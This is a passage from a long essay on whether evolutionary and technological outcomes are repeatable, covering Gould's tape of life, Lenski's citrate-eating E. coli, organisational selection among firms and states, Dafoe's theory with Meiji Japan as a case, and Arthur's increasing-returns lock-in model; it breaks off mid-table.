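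### Gould's tape and Conway Morris's reply

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made repeatability a central question in his book *Wonderful Life* (1989), about the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils some 500 million years old. Those animals had a much wider range of body plans than animals have now, but most of the plans died out. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* recounts the traditional reading, that the losers were inferior and "predictably doomed". Gould thought the survivors might simply have been lucky, for instance in escaping a catastrophe.

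Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different living world each time. If the tape ran a million times, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again". He accepted that selection keeps evolution within broad channels but thought each channel had room for a great many outcomes.

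Simon Conway Morris, one of the palaeontologists whose work on the fossils Gould relied on, drew the opposite conclusion, that "the evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited". According to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*, he compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along the easiest path to the ocean. His view fits the first section's example of a raindrop on the side of a valley, while Gould's fits the raindrop on the ridge.

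His evidence is convergence, which is separate lineages arriving at similar solutions. He has collected many cases. One that he gives in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010) is the rotating motor that drives the tails of swimming microbes. The motor evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another ancient group of single-celled organisms. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, a review from March 2026, adds examples from plant chemistry and treats it as known that evolution repeats itself.

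Lists of convergences have the same weakness as lists of simultaneous discoveries, because they leave out the failures. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times among the carnivores and once each in two other groups of mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators faced similar conditions and never evolved them. Blount and his co-authors counter with forms that evolved only once: elephants, octopuses, chameleons, the platypus and the human lineage. New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and kiwis, moas, flightless parrots and giant snails evolved there rather than substitutes that looked like mammals.

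*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes a more systematic survey by Geerat Vermeij of 78 major innovations in the history of life. He found that 55 had evolved more than once and 23 apparently only once. Those 23 were older on average, so their other origins may be missing from the fossil record. Vermeij concluded that the main features of evolution are repeatable and the details are contingent. But he defined independence loosely, so he may have counted some lineages as independent even though they had inherited the same useful genes.

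Repeatable results can take a long time to appear. Blount also reports a study of bryozoans, small colonial sea animals, in which two innovations depended on the earlier evolution of movable spines. The two innovations appeared 22 million and 33 million years after the spines did, and then evolved several times. The researchers concluded that only the timing was contingent. That is a reasonable conclusion about bryozoans, but knowing that a technology was inevitable would not help anyone forecast it if its timing could vary by 22 million years.

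### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Gould thought that nobody could run his experiment. The year before he published the idea, the biologist Richard Lenski had started a small version. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, identical except for a harmless genetic marker in half of them. Every day his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold over six to seven generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population, which they can later thaw and grow again.

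The populations have changed in similar ways. In all twelve, fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. The cells grew faster and became larger. All twelve lost the ability to live on a sugar called ribose, which the liquid doesn't contain, and at least three genes mutated in every population. But the exact mutations usually differed, and small differences in fitness persisted.

Other differences showed only when the environment changed. After 2,000 generations on glucose, the populations varied far more in how well they grew on maltose, another sugar. Michael Travisano and colleagues then took a clone from each population, founded three new populations from it and let them evolve on maltose. Within 1,000 generations their fitness had largely converged, so selection had mostly overridden the effects of their separate histories, at least on this measure.

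The main exception concerns citrate. The liquid contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose, enough to feed a much larger population. *E. coli* can digest citrate but cannot bring it into the cell when oxygen is present, and biologists have long used this inability to identify the species. The citrate is in the liquid only because a microbiologist added it to the recipe around 1950 for experiments with penicillin, and later laboratories kept the recipe.

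For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations used citrate. In January 2003, a member of the laboratory noticed that one flask was unusually cloudy. Cloudiness had always meant contamination before, so he discarded the population, and the laboratory restarted it from the frozen sample of generation 33,000. The restarted population also turned cloudy. Its bacteria were descendants of the original clone, not contaminants, and they were eating citrate.

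Tests on frozen samples showed that the first citrate users had appeared by generation 31,500. Their share of the population rose from 0.5 to 19 per cent and then fell to about 1 per cent, probably because rivals had become better at using glucose. The citrate users took over only after further mutations made them much better at using citrate, and the population grew several-fold.

### Replaying the citrate population

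Two explanations could account for why this change happened in only one of twelve populations, and so late. It may have needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time, or it may have depended on earlier mutations that only that population happened to have. Bad luck with common mutations was not a plausible explanation, because each population had gone through billions of mutations, far more than the number of possible single-letter changes in its DNA.

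Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, used the frozen samples to choose between the two explanations. They took clones from many points in the population's history, starting with the original ancestor, and let them evolve again. None of these clones could use citrate at the start. If the rare-mutation explanation was right, clones from every period should have been equally likely to produce citrate users. If earlier mutations mattered, later clones should have produced them more often.

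| Replay experiment | Replays | Replays that gave citrate users | Generation of the successful clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, about 3,700 generations | 72 | 4 | 30,500 to 32,500 |
| Plates with citrate as the food source, 59 days | 340 | 5 | 32,000 and 32,500 |
| Larger version of the plate experiment, 45 days | 2,800 | 8 | 20,000 to 32,000 |

No clone from before generation 20,000 produced a citrate user. The largest of the three experiments had the weakest statistical result, with a p-value of 0.08. If the clones did not differ, a pattern at least that lopsided would arise about one time in twelve. The p-values for the other two experiments were 0.009 and 0.0007, and the combined p-value for all three was less than 0.0001. The researchers rejected the rare-mutation explanation as insufficient.

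The two parts of the experiment test the two senses of contingency that Beatty distinguished. The twelve flasks began almost identical and one of them ended up very different, which is contingency as unpredictability. The replays began from different starting points and the outcome depended on which one was used, which is contingency as causal dependence. The right history made citrate use more likely, but it was still rare. In the largest experiment, only eight of the 2,000 replays that began with clones from generation 20,000 or later, or 0.4 per cent, produced citrate users.

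Later genetic work showed that the decisive mutation copied a stretch of DNA so that a gene for a citrate transporter, normally silent in the presence of oxygen, came under the control of a switch that is active in it. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the ability took so long to evolve. They found, according to the 2018 review by Blount and colleagues, that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial to the ancestor, but that early citrate users could not have competed with mutants that were rapidly improving on glucose. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful. It became slightly beneficial again only after further mutations, by which time competition over glucose had eased.

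Some microbiologists dispute the emphasis on contingency. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, agree that no other flask has produced citrate users in the two decades since, but think this gives a misleading impression of how hard the change is. Their team obtained new citrate users by selecting for them directly. This result is consistent with the replays, which concern Lenski's conditions, where glucose is always available first. It also shows that an outcome can be rare under one form of selection and attainable under another, so repeatability can be judged only for specified conditions.

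### How closely related the starting points are

Citrate use could be an exception, so Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies covering 17 species. Populations that began alike and evolved in the same environment usually changed in broadly the same direction. They were most similar in fitness, less similar in physical traits and least similar in their genes. Some populations did diverge. For example, five populations of algae that evolved in air rich in carbon dioxide split between two very different responses. The reviewers chose the studies for their variety, so the survey cannot be used to estimate how often populations diverge.

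Outside the laboratory, the best-known replay of evolution took place on Caribbean islands. Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Each island has several types of anole, and the types are much the same on all four. They differ in features such as leg and tail length, which suit them to different parts of the habitat. Family trees showed that the types had mostly evolved separately on each island, so a twig-dwelling anole in Cuba is generally more closely related to other Cuban anoles than to a twig-dwelling anole in Jamaica. A type rarely evolved twice on one island, presumably because the first lizards to fill the role kept others out.

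This is strong evidence for convergence, but all the species compared were anoles. Day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean have also branched into many species in similar surroundings, but they evolved a different set of types. Either subtle differences between the islands or the geckos' own ancestry could explain this. The effect of ancestry is clearer in woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar. Both dig grubs out of dead wood and eat them. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, thin finger, because each lineage adapted the body parts it already had.

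Across laboratory and field studies, the 2018 review finds fairly consistently that close relatives converge more often than distant ones. Shared ancestry gives them similar genes and similar ways of growing, so the same mutations are available to them and have similar effects. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that similar traits in different species have often come from independent mutations in the same genes. The higher rate of convergence among close relatives weakens premise 5, which requires the same winners from almost any start, because biologists have mostly observed the same winners from similar starts.

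Losos thinks adding examples to either side is no longer useful. He told The Source, in *Replaying the tape of life*, that the question to focus on is why convergence occurs in some cases and not in others.

### Basins of convergence

*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) offers terms for discussing that question. A basin of convergence is the range of situations in which a selection pressure pulls organisms towards the same result, called the attractor state. Sharks descend from early fish and dolphins from four-legged land mammals, but they have similar bodies. Here the basin is hunting fish in open water in a certain way, the attractor state is the streamlined shape, and the pressure comes from the physics of moving through water quickly without wasting energy.

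The drop of water on the valley side is already in a basin in this sense, but an organism has to enter a basin before the pull applies to it. Kulveit and Hadshar stress that every convergence is therefore contingent on something. Sharks and dolphins both had backbones, for example, and animals without backbones do not develop the same body under the same conditions. On this view, convergence and contingency are compatible, because an outcome can be almost certain inside a basin while entry to the basin depends on accidents.

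Kulveit and Hadshar also warn against mistaking common ancestry for convergence. They attribute the hooves of many animals, for example, to a shared ancestor. If a trait spread by inheritance, its prevalence shows that it isn't harmful, but is much weaker evidence that it is the best solution. The evidence for that depends on how many times the trait arose separately.

Separate origins can also mislead. Blount argues that repetition shows the power of selection only if the repeated outcome is the fittest one available. Otherwise, a shared history may have ruled out the alternatives before the replay began. He cites experiments with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs with no evolutionary past reached many different well-adapted end states, even in a very simple environment. As they accumulated a history, their evolution became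 more constrained to particular end states. An observer who saw only that later stage would find evolution highly repeatable and could easily conclude that no other outcome had ever been possible.

Prediction is difficult because it is hard to know where a basin ends. Three-spined sticklebacks, a sea fish, colonised many Canadian lakes after the last ice age. In a few lakes they split into two forms, one that feeds on the bottom and one that feeds in open water. This happened independently several times, yet most lakes have only one form, and their environments are no different from those of the lakes with two. The biologist J. D. McPhail suspected a historical cause and found that the sea had flooded the lakes with two forms again, 1,500 to 2,000 years after the first flood, bringing a second wave of colonists. Genetic evidence later supported him. We can therefore predict which lakes have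 both forms from their flooding history, but not from their present ecology, however much we know about it.

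## How competition selects among firms and states

Firms and states can evolve by selection if they meet Lewontin's three conditions: variation, differences in success, and inheritance. This is true even though they have no genes and are far less numerous than the bacteria in one of Lenski's flasks. Premises 2 to 4 of the selection argument are that firms and states meet these conditions. Economists and sociologists who have studied these premises disagree about whether organisations mostly change or mostly fail and are replaced by others. The answer greatly affects how long selection takes.

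### What takes the place of genes

In the 1940s, economists argued over whether businesses maximise profit, since many managers did not describe their decisions that way. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economists could make predictions without settling the question. A firm facing an uncertain future cannot know which action will bring the most profit, but the firms that survive are those that take in more than they spend, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

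Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. None of them knows which road it is, but an economist who does can predict where the traffic will soon be. The same reasoning applies if wages rise and every factory owner tells a survey that he won't change his workforce. Factories that already use less labour now have lower costs than the others, so they are more likely to survive, and the industry ends up with fewer workers per machine even if no owner has changed anything.

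In this account, innovation corresponds to mutation, imitation to heredity, and positive profit to natural selection. People copy firms that seem to do well, and sometimes improve on them by accident because they copy imperfectly.

Alchian also described limits to the process. A firm has to beat only its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Selection works only on forms that people have tried, and he doubted that people are most likely to try the forms most likely to succeed. A firm also can't rely on trial and error to find the best form when the fitness landscape has several peaks. He compared the firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a heap of stones, which can climb to the top of one stone but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the heap.

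Luck also plays a large part in which firms survive. Alchian used the mathematician Émile Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss loses the lead. Alchian reported that a hundred or so pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years if their heirs carried on. The standard formula gives slightly fewer, 78 and 8. A firm that has lasted a century may owe its survival to skill or to luck, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many firms started.

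Milton Friedman made the stronger claim in 1953 that natural selection leaves behind firms that behave as if they maximised profit. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls testing this in his doctoral dissertation with simple models of an industry. He found that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. The argument requires profitable firms to expand, for example. If a baker with an excellent recipe spends her profits on a house instead of a second bakery, the recipe's share of the bread trade stays the same. Winter also objected to Alchian that if a firm makes money by accident, nobody knows what it did right, so other firms cannot learn it.

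*An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) accounts for inheritance by treating routines as the genes of firms. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as setting prices, maintaining looms or choosing which research to fund, and it usually outlasts the employees who carry it out. When a profitable firm grows, its routines govern more of the industry's output. A firm with poor results looks for better routines, partly by studying its rivals. Firms, unlike animals, can therefore change their "genes" during their lives.

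The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman thought that organisations rarely change their structure quickly. A factory, for example, has machinery suited to one kind of production, staff trained for it, and managers who defend their own departments. In the theory they set out in *The population ecology of organizations* (1977), variety comes from founders who set up organisations in different ways, each organisation mostly keeps the form it began with, and failure removes the forms that do badly. Populations of organisations therefore change mainly through foundings and closures.

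They later argued that selection itself produces inertia. Singh and Lumsden (1990) explain the reasoning in their review of the field, *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*. Modern societies favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to reproduce its structure day after day, and a structure that reproduces itself well is hard to change.

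Young organisations fail more often than old ones. Their staff are still learning their roles, and the customers they want already deal with someone else. Most of the evidence that Singh and Lumsden reviewed supports this "liability of newness", although part of the pattern may arise simply because weak organisations die early. If a new form of organisation mostly appears in new firms, it starts with a handicap unrelated to its merits, and it can die out even if it is better than existing forms, as most beneficial mutations do.

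Which form survives also depends on how conditions vary. Hannan and Freeman predicted that specialists would outlast generalists when bad spells are frequent but short, because a specialist can survive until conditions improve. They expected generalists to do better only when the swings are long and large. Their study of restaurants agreed with these predictions, though Singh and Lumsden wanted more tests.

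Competition can preserve variety. The sociologist Glenn Carroll proposed that when a few large generalists dominate the centre of a market, small specialists do better at its edges. Predicting the winning form therefore requires knowing future conditions and whether there will be only one winner.

### How long replacement takes

If organisations never changed, a better form could spread only by growing faster than the others. How long that takes is a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of an industry that uses the new form, and suppose that this share of the industry grows s faster each year than the rest. The odds, p/(1 − p), then grow at the rate s, so their logarithm, the log-odds, rises by s a year. After t years,

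ln[p(t)/(1 − p(t))] = ln[p(0)/(1 − p(0))] + st

Going from 1 per cent to 99 per cent raises the log-odds by about 9.19, from −4.595 to 4.595, so the change takes about 9.19/s years.

| Growth advantage a year (s) | Years from 1% to 50% | Years from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 919 | 1,838 |
| 2% | 230 | 460 |
| 5% | 92 | 184 |
| 20% | 23 | 46 |

With an advantage of 2 per cent, the new form would have only about 7 per cent of the industry after a century. Few people living through that century would notice the replacement. The advantage would also have to last for all 460 years, while prices, laws and rival technologies changed.

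The strength of selection between two forms of organisation depends on the difference in their survival, not on how many organisations die. Suppose that 10 per cent of old-style firms and 8 per cent of new-style firms close each year, and that founders replace both kinds at the same rate. The industry loses nearly a tenth of its firms every year, but the new form's advantage is only about 2 per cent a year.

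Selection among societies can be as slow as the slower rows of the table imply. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, 1995) uses accounts of peoples in New Guinea to estimate how often whole groups disappeared. Between about 2 and 31 per cent did so per generation, depending on the region. Groups usually broke up after losing a war, and many of the survivors joined other groups. Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a practice that benefits groups would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. By the formula above, that corresponds to a growth advantage of 1 to 2 per cent a year.

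Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used the extinction rates of groups in New Guinea to estimate how fast selection among groups can spread a cultural trait. They concluded that groups replace one another too slowly to explain the many cultural changes that take less than 500 years. Factories and conscript armies spread in far less time, so either they gave a much larger advantage than the traits that spread in New Guinea, or most firms and states adopted them before rivals could replace them.

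### Imitation, and imitation for the wrong reasons

Copying can be much faster. Suppose that each year a fraction c of organisations each look at one other organisation, chosen at random, and switch if it uses the better form. The log-odds then rise by c a year, so the same formula applies with c in place of s. The formula no longer includes the size of the advantage. If a fifth of organisations look each year, the new form spreads from 1 to 99 per cent of organisations in 46 years, even if its advantage is only 2 per cent. The speed depends on how often organisations look and how readily they recognise an improvement.

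Imitation helps the selection argument by shortening the process from centuries to decades. It also weakens the argument, because a form that merely looks better spreads just as fast as one that is better.

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell (1983) thought that much imitation is of that kind. *The Iron Cage Revisited* asked why organisations are so alike, whereas Hannan and Freeman had asked why there are so many kinds. It described three pressures towards similarity. Coercive pressure comes from governments, funders and other organisations that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers to copy an organisation that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods in the same schools and take them from job to job.

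All three can operate without evidence that they make the organisation more effective. A university might set up a planning office because its funders expect one, because a more famous university has one, or because its new administrator trained in planning. DiMaggio and Powell accepted that the first organisations to adopt a practice often want better results. But once enough have adopted it, the rest may do so mainly to look legitimate.

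Alchian had similarly interpreted standard price markups and "orthodox" accounting ratios as codified rules for imitating past success. Managers also use these rules to excuse inaction, because nobody blames them if imitating others goes wrong.

Singh and Lumsden report a related pattern in the founding of organisations. When a form of organisation is rare, each new example makes it more familiar and encourages people to found more. Competition for resources begins to discourage founders only once the form is common. A form can therefore gain, for a while, from being common as well as from being effective.

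If nearly every firm or state has a certain structure, that is therefore only weak evidence that the structure works. Stronger evidence would be that organisations performed better after adopting it, or that those without it failed more often under the same conditions. So Premise 4 should require that people copy the features that caused the success, which is much harder than copying the organisation's overall appearance.

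### How much inefficiency competition allows

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they would not if competition quickly removed or converted the less effective ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined manufacturing industry in the United States, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found average ratios of more than five to one in China and India.

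Part of the productivity gap between plants may come from measurement, since researchers often have to infer a plant's output from its revenue, which makes plants that can charge high prices look more productive. The gap could also be wide because the best plants keep improving and the others are always behind. But the same plants tend to stay ahead or behind from year to year, which suggests that a plant can remain well below the best for a long time without shutting down.

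Competition makes a difference where it is strong. Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which hardens too quickly to travel far, so each plant competes only with its neighbours. Where many plants were close together, so that customers could easily switch suppliers, average productivity was higher and there were fewer very unproductive plants.

*Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, 2007) compares 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. It uses interviews with managers to score each firm on 18 practices, such as tracking performance, setting targets and promoting good workers. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak and where a family had passed control of the firm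 to the eldest son.

Bloom and other colleagues later tested whether better management causes higher productivity. They gave free consulting to some plants in large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that received little. Productivity rose by about 17 per cent in the first year. Imitation had worked badly in this industry because many owners had not heard of the practices or doubted that they would pay. Competition also failed to remove badly run firms, partly because tariffs kept foreign cloth expensive and partly because owners of well-run firms would not expand beyond what their relatives could supervise.

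Defenders of the selection argument can reply that entry, exit and takeover still move workers and capital towards better firms, even if many poor ones remain at any time. For example, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all productivity growth in American retailing in the 1990s came from more productive new shops displacing less productive ones that closed, and that shops opened by large national chains played a major part. Takeovers can work even faster, because a buyer can put its own routines into an existing plant without waiting for it to fail.

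The reply is a good defence of premise 3 as a tendency, but not as a rule that less effective firms must soon disappear. A firm that can survive for many years at half the productivity of the best firms can largely organise work as its owners, workers or government prefer.

### Competition between societies

Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism applies the same reasoning to whole societies. The medieval historian Lynn White wrote that a new device opens a door but does not compel anyone to go through it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe agreed that technology opens the door but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". His argument has five steps.

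1. A new technology makes new ways of living, working or fighting possible.
2. Each group can ignore it, ban it or use it however it likes.
3. At least one group uses it in a way that brings wealth or military power.
4. Other groups come under pressure from that group, through trade, threats or invasion.
5. They adopt the technology too, or lose resources to the groups that have.

Step 3 needs only one willing group, so the theory predicts that a technology will spread even if nobody intends it to and nearly everyone would prefer a world without it. The theory also predicts the spread of the institutions that the technology needs. A society that wants modern artillery has to be able to raise taxes, train gunners and make steel, or pay someone else who can.

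Competitive pressure can work without a war, because people anticipate it. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel, where a bad design can fail without crashing an aeroplane. Governments do something similar when they study other countries' wars and reform their own armies before anyone attacks.

The philosopher Christopher Bertram had proposed a similar mechanism in *International Competition in Historical Materialism* (1990). Karl Marx thought that a society's economic relations tend to be ones that help its productive powers grow, and G. A. Cohen had defended this claim in 1978. Critics asked what would cause this, since rulers often benefit from arrangements that hold production back. Bertram's answer was rivalry between states. A society whose economic relations hold back production falls behind in wealth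 and arms, and then either a stronger society imposes change on it or its own rulers reform it to prevent that.

This answer makes the claim easier to defend, because a single society can stagnate for centuries without contradicting it. But it also makes the claim less useful for studying a particular country, because the mechanism applies to competing societies as a group and can't be used to predict when any one of them must change or fall.

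Much of the evidence for theories of this kind comes from wars. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that military historians can be determinists without realising it, especially when they write about "revolutions in military affairs", in which new technology supposedly transforms warfare. Walton adds that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative too. If so, governments may buy a weapon because they believe in it, and its spread will then look like selection whether or not the weapon wins wars.

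### Japan after 1853

Dafoe uses Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns as a test case of a society that chose against what military competition would have required. From the early seventeenth century, these military rulers restricted contact with foreigners and brought gun-making under central control. Gunsmiths continued to make matchlock guns in small numbers, so Dafoe goes too far when he claims that the Japanese lost the technology of firearms altogether. But Japanese weapons changed little for more than 200 years, while European and American ones improved greatly.

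Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, suggested that the sea made this possible. Japan was hard to invade, so the shoguns could fall a long way behind without much danger. Rulers on the open steppe of Central Asia would have had far less freedom to do so.

In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with four warships and demanded that it open to trade. Two of the ships were steamers, which could move against the wind. Perry displayed his guns and promised to return with more ships. He came back the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogunate signed a treaty opening two ports.

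About fifteen years of upheaval followed. The shogunate tried to reform and began buying Western ships and training Western-style troops, but opponents overthrew it in 1868 and took power in the emperor's name. Over the next decade the new Meiji government abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and ended the stipends of the samurai, the hereditary warriors at the top of the old order. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

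The case fits Dafoe's steps well. Japan's choice lasted only until a stronger power was willing and able to overturn it, and the final pressure clearly came from outside. The case also combines the two ways a population of organisations can change. The country adapted and survived, but its old government changed too slowly and lost power within fifteen years, much as Hannan and Freeman would expect of an organisation so invested in its original structure.

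The conversion involved much deliberate copying. DiMaggio and Powell give Meiji Japan as one of their most dramatic examples of imitation. The government sent officials to France to study the courts, the army and the police, to Britain for the navy and the postal system, and to the United States for banking and art education. It later modelled its army on Germany's instead, after the German states had beaten France in 1871. That change looks like learning from the results of competition, but the copying of art education does not, nor does the Meiji elite's adoption of Western hats and ballroom dancing.

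Military pressure seems to have narrowed some of Japan's choices much more than others. Japan probably could not have resisted foreign navies without steamships, modern guns, an effective tax system and trained troops. But the powers that threatened it included a republic, a parliamentary monarchy and an autocracy, so military competition did not determine which form of government Japan should have. Its leaders wrote their own constitution, which placed the emperor at its centre.

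Japan is also only one case, and Dafoe chose it because it is unusually clear. Other countries responded differently to similar threats. China lost a war to Britain in 1842 and was still attempting only partial reforms fifty years later. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent with little industry, helped by its position between British and French territory. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896 with largely imported rifles and hardly any industry of its own. These examples suggest that a society under military pressure must find some way to defend itself, but that copying its rivals' whole industrial system is only one option.

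### Free choices within a constrained whole

Dafoe, like Misa, holds that close studies tend to find choice, while long-range studies tend to find constraint. He thinks both findings can be right, and illustrates this with imaginary researchers who study waves. Some attribute ripples to wind and others to thrown stones. Both groups dismiss an eccentric colleague who has noticed that the water rises and falls with the position of the Moon. He cannot explain how the Moon could move water, but he has found a real pattern that the others miss because they study single ripples.

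The travellers from Chicago show how the two findings fit together. Every driver chooses a road freely, and a biographer of any one of them would find no compulsion. Yet after a few hours, nearly all the traffic is on the road with the petrol stations, because drivers on the other roads have run out of petrol. Selection limited which drivers could keep going, but it did not influence which road any of them chose.

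Dafoe points out that a few people can start a new kind of art or way of living whenever they like, but for it to spread everywhere, they need money and no opposition from powerful groups. He describes several levels of selection. Psychology and culture are at the bottom, economic and military competition is above them, and the natural environment is at the top, since a society can win its wars and still exhaust its soil. Each level limits what can last at the levels below it.

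Dafoe's British example, which comes from the historian Thomas Hughes, is electricity. Britain at first had many small local power companies, which Hughes thought suited its tradition of local democracy. Dafoe says this system lasted until the Second World War, when it became too expensive to keep. But Parliament set up the board that built the national grid in 1926, and most of the grid was working by the mid-1930s, so cost had already driven much of the change in peacetime. The example still shows a political preference surviving for decades while people were willing to pay for it, and then giving way.

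How much freedom a group has to refuse a technology depends on how large a disadvantage refusal creates and how long rivals take to exploit it. Tokugawa Japan had more than 200 years, or about eight generations, before rivals did so. For someone born there in 1700, the choice to do without modern guns was as real as any political choice, and its eventual reversal came too late to affect that person's life.

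Dafoe acknowledges that the theory is also hard to test. Leaders who anticipate competition often come to believe in the reforms it requires. A historian reading their letters will find enthusiasm for military greatness or free trade, and may reasonably conclude that ideology caused the reforms. Wars are rare, so a close study of a single decade will seldom observe competition directly. But if anticipated competition can explain every reform, no evidence could count against the theory. A fair test has to compare societies under different degrees of threat to see whether the more threatened ones reformed sooner.

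### What the theory needs

Competition between societies can narrow outcomes as much as Dafoe suggests only under certain conditions, one of which is strong rivalry. He accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era. Wiblin gave the example of Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and does not design its housing policy to deter a French invasion. Dafoe replied that the fear of losing ground to an adversary still strongly influences domestic politics. That is true, but this fear affects some policies far more than others. A government is more likely to think about rivals when it funds chip factories than when it reforms its schools.

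The advantage also has to be large and take effect quickly. Perry's steam warships gave him an overwhelming advantage that anyone on the shore could see. A school system that raises economic growth by a tenth of a percentage point may be worth more in the long run. But by the formula, replacement alone would take more than 9,000 years to raise its share from 1 to 99 per cent, and the benefit is too small for foreign visitors to notice and copy.

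Inheritance is more reliable for machines than for ways of organising people. A country can buy a warship and take it apart, but it can't buy the habits of a competent navy, and observers often disagree about which habits matter. When Japan copied the German army, it had to decide whether Germany had won in 1871 because of its general staff, railways, artillery or schools. If imitators copy the wrong feature, the one that gave the advantage doesn't spread, even though competition continues to reward the societies that have it.

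Selection works slowly, and conditions have to stay similar while competitors are replaced. It is also less reliable with few competitors. An industry may have thousands of firms, but the world has about 200 states and only a handful of great powers. With so few, an unlucky battle or a bad ruler can remove a good structure before other states copy it, just as chance removes most beneficial mutations while they are rare.

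Finally, competition selects only if nobody can suspend it. A government can suspend it among firms by granting a monopoly, imposing a tariff or rescuing a failing bank. States have no government above them, but they sometimes act together to reverse the result of a war. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition drove it out within seven months. States can also agree to limit how they compete, with varying success.

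Protecting an industry from competition at home can weaken a state in its competition with other states. A government can shield home weavers from factories for as long as its voters will pay for more expensive cloth. But if a hostile neighbour uses the wealth from its own factories to build a larger navy, the policy becomes a military risk, and the government may abandon it even though nothing has changed in the cloth trade at home. This is the strongest part of Dafoe's theory, because it explains how competition can return after a government has suspended it. It also implies that a country without hostile neighbours can protect its weavers for a very long time.

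## How accidents and early adoption can decide the outcome

The replacement formula in the previous section used a fixed advantage. A form that grew 2 per cent a year faster than its rivals did so whether 1 per cent of firms used it or 99 per cent. But for many technologies, the advantage grows with use. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, and engineers learn more about how to improve the next model of an aircraft when more are in service. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. It is a serious problem for premise 5, that the same few structures win from almost any start, because a technology can get ahead by luck and then win because it is ahead.

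### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of increasing returns is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the colours stand for two technologies, each new ball is an adopter who copies a randomly chosen earlier adopter.

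The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both are black is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The same thing happens with more draws. Any particular order of k reds and n − k blacks has the probability

k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) for every k, so all the possible numbers of red draws are equally likely.

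The share of red balls still settles towards a fixed value. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another one moves the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But at the start, every final share between 0 and 100 per cent was equally likely. The early draws matter most. If the first ball is red, red already has a 75 per cent chance of ending up in the majority. After 100 draws, the final share will usually be within ten percentage points of the current one, so someone who arrives then can forecast it well, even though nobody could at the start.

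Without the feedback, luck averages out. If the person tosses a fair coin to choose the colour of each new ball, the share of red approaches one half every time.

### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Both colours survive in the urn. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist Brian Arthur, describes a stronger process in which one technology takes the whole market. The model became famous through a later version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Getting the paper into a journal took six years and 14 rewrites, according to IIASA, the research institute in Austria that issued the original.

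In the model, which uses invented numbers, people replace their worn-out machines one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

| Adopter | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of A | 6 + 0.1 for each earlier adopter of B |
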